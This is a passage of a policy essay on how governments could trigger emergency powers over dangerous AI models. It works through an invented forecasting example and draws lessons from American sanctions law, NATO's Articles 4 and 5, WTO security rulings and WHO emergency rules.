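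RAND's Robot Insurgency players lend the general idea some support, because they also looked for measures worth taking regardless of who was to blame. They chose to protect critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots.

The method cannot replace a trigger, and Mengesha and colleagues say that it doesn't specify one. But it may make the trigger matter less, because a government can appoint a lead agency and set up contacts with AI companies without proving that anyone is a threat. Containing a model that millions of people use burdens others, so somebody still has to decide when the danger justifies it.

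### One capability and three observers

Suppose a company in one country has a model that can break into hardened networks unaided. A government wants to know how an ally of that country, a neutral state and a rival will react. It could proceed as follows.

1. **Write a question with a checkable answer.** "Will this state feel threatened?" won't do. "Will its government restrict this model, or officially call it a national security threat, by 31 December 2027?" will.
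2. **Fix the facts.** Every forecaster reads the same description of the test results, the model's safeguards, who controls the weights and which other models can do the same.
3. **Find a starting rate.** Researchers count how often each state reacted this way to comparable technology, such as foreign telecoms equipment or encryption.
4. **Add other evidence.** This includes surveys in each state, wargames with its former officials, its declared red lines and any warning indicators.
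5. **Collect the forecasts.** At least ten people give probabilities separately, compare their reasons and revise their answers. The organisers take the median.
6. **Ask different people about the danger.** Technical and regional experts estimate the chance that someone will use the model for a serious attack on each state by the same date if nobody restricts it. They should not see the forecasts of fear, which might influence them.
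7. **Score the forecasts and repeat.** The organisers publish the scores and ask again every six months, or sooner if the model's abilities or its holder change.

All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Ally | Neutral state | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Final forecast that it will react | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| Estimated chance of a serious attack on it | 5% | 15% | 5% |
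| Did it react? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score of the final forecast | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The rival is the most likely to react but is in no more danger than the ally. The holder's government might offer the rival an inspection or an explanation of what the model is for. The neutral state is in three times as much danger but is much less likely to react than the rival, so it needs a warning and help repairing its software. If the government had forecast only fear, it would have concentrated on the rival and might have neglected the neutral state.

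The last row uses the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a reaction, 0 for none). For the neutral state this is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The final forecasts average 0.19. The starting rates alone would have averaged 0.30, so the extra evidence improved the forecasts in this example.

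Three outcomes prove very little, since the average would have been 0.06 if the neutral state had not reacted. A government would need dozens of forecasts before it could trust the method. It could get 120 in two years by asking about ten capabilities and three states every six months, but the forecasts would not be fully independent, because one frightening incident could change many answers at once.

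The estimates of danger are harder to score. The experts forecast what would happen without a restriction, so if a government restricts the model, nobody learns whether they were right. The organisers could leave those forecasts unscored, but that would exclude the cases that worried governments most. They could also score smaller questions that can be answered whether or not the model is restricted, such as whether a second laboratory can reproduce the test result or whether a comparable open model appears within six months.

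### When a state gains by sounding afraid

Threat estimates become less reliable once they have legal consequences. Suppose an agreement among allies lets a member demand restrictions on a foreign model if it reports at least a 10% chance of a serious attack. A government that privately believes the chance is 5% may report 20% if the restriction would protect its own AI companies. Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe, but this exaggeration would worsen the government's expected score by only 0.0225, which is too little to outweigh a large commercial advantage.

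Exaggeration would also make fear harder to forecast. Forecasters learn how a state reacts from its past behaviour, but the state would have shown less alarm before the agreement gave it a reason to exaggerate. They might learn to predict the new behaviour quite well, but they would then be predicting which claims benefit the state rather than how afraid it is. States can also hide real fear, because admitting it might reveal a weakness in their defences.

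A government could give more weight to reactions that are expensive or disruptive. A state that takes its ministries' systems offline or spends heavily on repairing software is more likely to be afraid than one whose foreign minister gives a speech. Leaders may need reminding of this, since Yarhi-Milo found that they sometimes overlook such signals in favour of vivid ones. The agreement could also require a state to show its evidence to independent experts, who would produce their own estimate of the danger. The state's claim could then start a review but not a shutdown.

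Another option is to make the state that demands a restriction accept the same limits on its own comparable models. This would discourage frivolous claims between countries with similar abilities. It would do much less to restrain a country with no frontier model, which would have nothing to give up.

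## What happened when law used threat or war as the trigger

Governments have long claimed threats in order to gain legal powers. American sanctions law has used both war and threat as triggers. NATO's treaty has one of each, and trade and health law have their own triggers. Nobody wrote these rules with AI in mind, but their history offers evidence on whether a threat trigger leads to false alarms and endless emergencies, whether a war trigger comes too late, and whether outside review helps.

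### A war power that spread into peacetime

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917, after the US entered the First World War. It was one of 22 statutes from 1916 and 1917 that gave the president control over private property for the war, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024). The president could block trade with enemies, censor foreign communications and regulate transfers of money abroad. "Enemy" included anyone living in enemy territory, which could include an American in Berlin.

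For its first 16 years, the Trading with the Enemy Act's emergency powers applied only in wartime. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt used the Act to close the country's banks during a panic, although the US was at peace. Congress approved the closure three days later and widened the Act to cover any national emergency the president declared. Later presidents used it to freeze foreign assets and restrict exports, and the government cited it in court to defend a tariff on all imports. In the 1970s congressional committees found that the US had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years.

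An emergency AI law that applied only during armed conflict would face the same pressure the first time a model caused serious harm in peacetime. Legislators might then widen it as hastily as Congress did in 1933.

In 1977 Congress put war and other emergencies under separate laws. It confined the 1917 Act to wartime again, apart from a few existing programmes such as the Cuba embargo, and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for peacetime. IEEPA lets a president freeze assets and block a wide range of transactions after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad.

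The war trigger has hardly mattered since. Under the 1917 Act a war begins when Congress declares it, and Congress last did so in 1942. The threat trigger has been much faster. President George H. W. Bush froze Iraqi government assets on 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait. A trigger based on actual fighting would not need a formal declaration, but if it had required American participation, Bush would have had to wait until January 1991, which would have given Iraq five months to move money.

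### Emergencies that outlive their causes

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president declares an emergency by proclamation and names the laws the government will use. The declaration expires after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026).

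Presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act by 24 June 2026. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* shows that at least 47 were still in force, 24 of them more than ten years old. Trump declared another on 26 August, over the security of the electricity grid (The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026)). Declarations have become more frequent. Joe Biden declared 11 in four years, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, and Trump declared as many in the first 17 months of his second term.

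Most of these emergencies rely on IEEPA. By September 2025 presidents had declared 77 emergencies under it, 46 of which were still running, and Casey and colleagues found that they often last nearly a decade. The oldest began in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but on 3 November 2026 Trump renewed the emergency for another year because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" (White House, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, 2026).

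Trump has also renewed the emergency that George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That emergency, now in its 25th year of renewals, brought terrorism sanctions with it. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official quoted in Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, thinks nobody decided to make the sanctions permanent and that presidents kept renewing them because letting them lapse was "unthinkable".

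An emergency can last for decades and still have begun with a real threat. The Iran emergency began after hostages were taken, and Congress has often told presidents to use IEEPA for sanctions. A more common failure than the false alarm is that a crisis power becomes a normal way to make policy. Since 1983 presidents have declared six emergencies just to keep ordinary export controls running after the statute behind them lapsed, and the latest has been in force since August 2001. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin describe many emergency powers as "near-blank checks", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

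The best recent candidate for a false alarm is the energy emergency Trump declared in January 2025, mainly on the grounds that the country's energy supply was inadequate and prices were too high. Grist's *Trump vowed to stop an 'energy emergency.'* reports that the Energy Department used emergency orders to stop coal plants from retiring. Keeping one Michigan plant open cost Midwestern electricity customers a net total of almost $300 million. When the war with Iran caused a real fuel shortage in 2026, the emergency powers did nothing to lower prices. Not everyone would call this a false alarm. The administration argued that the grid was under strain and needed every plant, although the utilities that ran the plants had been trying to close them.

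### Why Congress hardly ever ends one

Congress has ended only one of the 91 emergencies. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before the Biden administration had planned to.

Under the 1976 Act, a simple majority in each chamber could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court found that kind of procedure unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress switched to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, and Trump vetoed both resolutions.

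In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canadian goods, about 15 votes short of the number needed to override a veto. It voted the same way that autumn, but the House had blocked all such measures, according to *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada*, from Senator Kaine's office. The House passed its own resolution on 11 February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* predicted that Trump would veto it if the Senate agreed.

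The rule for what happens when nobody acts is therefore very important. An American emergency continues if the president wants it to and Congress can't find a two-thirds majority to end it. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have reversed this by ending emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. The bill cleared committees in both chambers in December 2024 with only one vote against, then stalled, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*.

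### What the Supreme Court checked

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. Several companies and 12 states sued, and on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The government had relied on a phrase in IEEPA that lets presidents "regulate" importation. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that these words "cannot bear such weight" and that no earlier president had read the Act this way.

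The Supreme Court's ruling was a major limit on IEEPA, but it came late. According to the Congressional Research Service, lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions, so the government kept collecting the money until the Supreme Court ruled. The justices decided only whether IEEPA authorises tariffs, not whether the trade deficit was an unusual and extraordinary threat. A month later, Trump renewed the emergency over the trade deficit.

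Somin thinks courts should examine whether an emergency exists. In The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, he argues that an emergency is a sudden, unexpected crisis, and he quotes a 1970s House report that described emergencies as "rare and brief". Trump's order would probably not meet that definition, since its title describes the trade deficits as "persistent".

A government that loses in court may also turn to another statute. Trump used other tariff laws after the ruling. Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, did much the same in 2020 after the state's highest court struck down the law behind her COVID-19 orders, according to the Mackinac Center's *Trump, Whitmer and the Problem of Emergency Powers*. A limit in an AI emergency law would restrain officials much less if they could use export law instead, as they did against Anthropic in June 2026.

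### NATO's two triggers

NATO's founding treaty has a threat trigger in Article 4 and a war trigger in Article 5. Under Article 4, members consult whenever, "in the opinion of any of them", a member's territory, independence or security is under threat (Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *NATO's Article 4*), so one member's judgment is enough. Article 5 requires an armed attack. Members then treat it as an attack on all of them, and each takes the action it considers necessary.

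NATO members have used Article 5 once, after 11 September 2001. They agreed to it provisionally the next day and confirmed it three weeks later, after the US had shown that the attack came from abroad. A war trigger can therefore work quickly, but only after an attack. According to NATO, members have used Article 4 nine times, all since 2003. The dates and causes below come mostly from Kommersant's *Как применялась 4-я статья устава НАТО*, and several of the responses come from the Belfer Center's *NATO's Article 5 Explained*.

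| Date | Who asked | Why | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | Turkey | Danger from the coming Iraq war | An operation to defend Turkey's border |
| June 2012 | Turkey | Syria shot down a Turkish jet | Turkey chose diplomacy |
| October 2012 | Turkey | Syrian shells killed five people | Patriot air-defence missiles |
| March 2014 | Poland | Russia's aggression in Ukraine | Forces in the Black Sea, more aid for Ukraine |
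| July 2015 | Turkey | Terrorist attacks | A statement of solidarity |
| February 2020 | Turkey | Air strikes killed Turkish soldiers | A condemnation and more air defences |
| February 2022 | Eight eastern members | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Stronger defences in eastern Europe |
| September 2025 | Poland | Russian drones in its airspace | More air defences in eastern Europe |
| September 2025 | Estonia | Russian fighters in its airspace | A condemnation |

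Six of the nine Article 4 requests led to practical help, and none required members to agree that a war had started. Article 4 and IEEPA both depend on a government's own opinion that a threat exists, yet successive presidents have declared IEEPA emergencies while NATO's members have seldom used Article 4. The most likely reason is that declaring an IEEPA emergency lets a president freeze billions of dollars, whereas an Article 4 request by itself only gets a meeting.

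Governments can hesitate to use a threat trigger even when it leads only to consultation, as with NATO's Article 4. On 20 November 2026 missiles fell on Polish territory, and Polish investigators identified three Russian cruise missiles, though Russia denied responsibility. Poland planned to invoke Article 4 but settled for an emergency meeting. The NATO secretary general's office had reportedly asked members to hold back because frequent use would make the article meaningless, according to Kommersant's *Rapporteur* (2026). By 2 December some European members were avoiding formal requests because they weren't sure how much support the US would give (Defence24's *Russian missiles in Poland. Allies cautious over NATO Article 4*). A public request could have shown Russia that the alliance was divided.

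NATO members can still consult each other without formally invoking the treaty. In August they met to discuss airspace violations in Poland and Romania, and NATO (2026) announced their support for both countries. An AI law could likewise let a worried government request a confidential review before it makes a public declaration.

### What a two-stage trigger gains

A two-stage arrangement allows a mild measure on weak evidence and a severe one only on stronger evidence. IEEPA has had a version of this since 2001. A president can freeze foreign property after declaring a threat, but can confiscate it only if the US is fighting or has been attacked. In March 2003, George W. Bush used the power to confiscate about $1.7 billion in Iraqi assets that his father had frozen in 1990. If the two countries had made peace instead, the US could have returned the money.

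Requiring a second warning before using the severe measure can bring a large gain. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, the warning was right 90 times and wrong 4,995 times, and using the severe measure on every warning led to a loss of 5,985 units. If a second, independent warning of the same quality is required, the severe measure is used in 81 of the real dangers and about 250 of the harmless cases.

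Suppose an unnecessary first-stage review does a twentieth as much harm as an unnecessary use of the severe measure. Waiting for the second warning then does about 2,380 units of harm in total, even though it misses nine real dangers that the first warning caught.

This assumes that no harm occurs between the two warnings. If about 45% of the harm from the 81 confirmed dangers happened during the wait, neither approach would be better than the other. A two-stage trigger is therefore a good choice when the first measure can contain the danger, as an asset freeze does, but not when a model's weights could appear online during the review.

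### Who decides whether there is an emergency?

International trade law puts war and threat in the same clause. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to limit their trade barriers, but can take action they consider necessary for their essential security interests "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". For decades it was unclear whether a WTO panel could check a government's claim that such an emergency existed.

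The first ruling came in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. In 2016 Russia had restricted the movement of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Central Asia. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that it alone could judge the matter. The panel disagreed, reasoning that the words "it considers" apply to whether an action is necessary but not to whether an emergency exists, which is a question of fact. An emergency had to involve something like armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes were not enough.

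Russia still won the case. The panel found that its relations with Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014, partly because the UN General Assembly had recognised the conflict and other countries had imposed sanctions over it. The panel then asked only whether Russia had acted in good faith and whether its measures were a plausible way to protect its security. In the American tariff case, the Supreme Court did almost the reverse, examining the measure but not whether there was an emergency. A court reviewing an AI order could examine both the emergency and the measure.

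The US had told the panel that no outsider may review a national security claim. This position has some force, because a government can't always show its intelligence to three trade experts, and one that truly feared for its safety would ignore a ruling against it. But if no outsider could review the claim, a government could excuse any tariff by calling it a security measure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is an International Emergency* criticises the US position for this reason.

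Later panels used the 2019 reasoning against the US. In December 2022 they rejected its claim that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium, because a global glut of metal was not the required kind of emergency. The US refused to remove the tariffs and appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which could not hear the case because the US had blocked the appointment of judges to it. Outside reviewers can rule clearly on whether there is an emergency, but someone has to enforce their ruling.

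### A checklist for health emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) has the most detailed threat trigger of all. When a country detects an unusual outbreak, its officials answer four questions from the International Health Regulations:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

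A country that answers yes to at least two of the four questions must notify the WHO within 24 hours. This first stage is deliberately sensitive, and 11 of the 16 possible sets of answers require notification. A few diseases, such as smallpox, require it whatever the answers. The WHO's director-general then takes advice from a committee of experts and decides whether to declare an international emergency.

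The second stage failed badly in 2014. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March, and the aid group Médecins Sans Frontières warned in June that the epidemic was out of control. The WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the notification, when more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000. In internal emails later obtained by the Associated Press, senior officials worried that a declaration could anger the affected countries and harm their economies. The WHO had also been accused of exaggerating the threat of the 2009 flu pandemic, which was mild, and this may have made it more cautious.

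The notification rule worked, but the people responsible for the next decision had reasons to wait. An AI law could have the same weakness if a minister had to decide whether to act against the country's most valuable company because of a frightening test result. Publishing the advisers' recommendation the day they make it would at least make delay more embarrassing.

Since September 2025 the regulations have had a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency". It covers a contagious disease that is spreading widely or is very likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social and economic disruption, and needs a stronger international response. The WHO can act on high risk alone, before hospitals fill. But the new tier sits above the existing emergency and would not have fixed the Ebola delay. Negotiators discussed a lower-level "early action alert", which might have helped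 more, but left it out. The US rejected all the changes.

### Testing Frazier's limits

In October 2026 Kevin Frazier, who wrote the Cato Institute proposal on emergency powers, suggested four limits on American state governors' powers in an AI emergency: an objective trigger, quick approval by the legislature, a fixed duration and a short list of permitted measures. Existing disaster laws have few of these limits. According to the Cato Institute, many cover any "man-made" event that endangers life or property, and let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

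There is a good case for an objective trigger. Frazier cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity and another 46% thought it at least moderately likely. A trigger based on public anxiety would already have fired. IEEPA's requirement of an "unusual and extraordinary threat" has filtered out very little because nobody outside the White House has to agree that one exists. Frazier's trigger would use findings from an independent technical body, which is closer to the WTO panel's approach. The Ebola case shows that such a body also needs a deadline.

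The American record supports legislative approval even more strongly. If every federal emergency had needed a yearly vote to continue, Congress would have held 47 votes in the past year, and it would probably have moved many old sanctions into ordinary law, where they belong. But legislators can approve emergencies out of habit. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French parliament extended the state of emergency six times over two years, then made some of the emergency powers permanent.

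A time limit alone does little. American emergencies already expire after a year unless the president renews them, which takes only a short notice. Frazier's proposal is much stronger because each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. A fixed list of measures should also help, since the clearest court ruling against a use of IEEPA concerned a measure the Act did not mention.

The main objection to these limits is that they slow the response. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, argues that the reforms after COVID-19 mostly damaged governors' ability to respond without making them more accountable. Schwab counts sixteen states that moved emergency power towards their legislatures. In Kentucky a governor's disaster orders expire after 30 days unless legislators extend them, and in a long disaster the legislature may have trouble meeting.

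Frazier replies that a governor could still act in the first hours. The vote, the time limit and the list of measures would not delay the first decision, but the objective trigger could, because an independent body might need days to examine a model. The simplest fix is to let the governor order mild, reversible measures for about three days while the body works, and to require its finding before anything stronger. Roosevelt's bank closure suggests that legislators can also act quickly. According to the blog Notice & Comment, even some scholars who defend emergency powers want court review and clear expiry dates.

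### Where AI differs

These laws mostly deal with foreign governments, armies and diseases. Private companies usually hold frontier models, and in the US those companies may well be American. This makes IEEPA awkward to use, because it requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad. The Act also bars presidents from restricting "informational materials", and courts relied on that exception in 2020 to block Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too.

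One advantage of private ownership is that companies can sue the government. Importers' lawsuits overturned the tariffs, whereas few people with a stake in the Iran emergency could persuade an American court to examine it. But a company may depend too much on the government's goodwill to sue, particularly after a threat like the Pentagon's to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

AI also changes faster than the usual legal timetable. If open models trail the frontier by four to six months, anyone could have been downloading an equivalent model for six to eight months by the time a one-year emergency first came up for renewal. The order would still burden its target but protect almost nobody. An AI emergency should therefore last weeks or a few months, and each renewal should require evidence that the restriction still prevents something.

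Secret evidence may be the hardest problem. Investigators can photograph missile fragments in a Polish field, and the WTO panel could rely on public UN resolutions. But evidence about an AI model may consist of classified tests or a company's private records, and publishing the details could help attackers. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies a right to go to court, but that right would protect them much less if the judge saw only the government's conclusion.

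Britain has a partial remedy for the problem of secret evidence in some national security cases. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the evidence and challenges it on behalf of the person it concerns. After seeing it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. This restriction would be a serious handicap in a dispute over an AI model, because the developer's engineers might be the only people who could spot a faulty test. A court could appoint its own cleared engineers to rerun the test.
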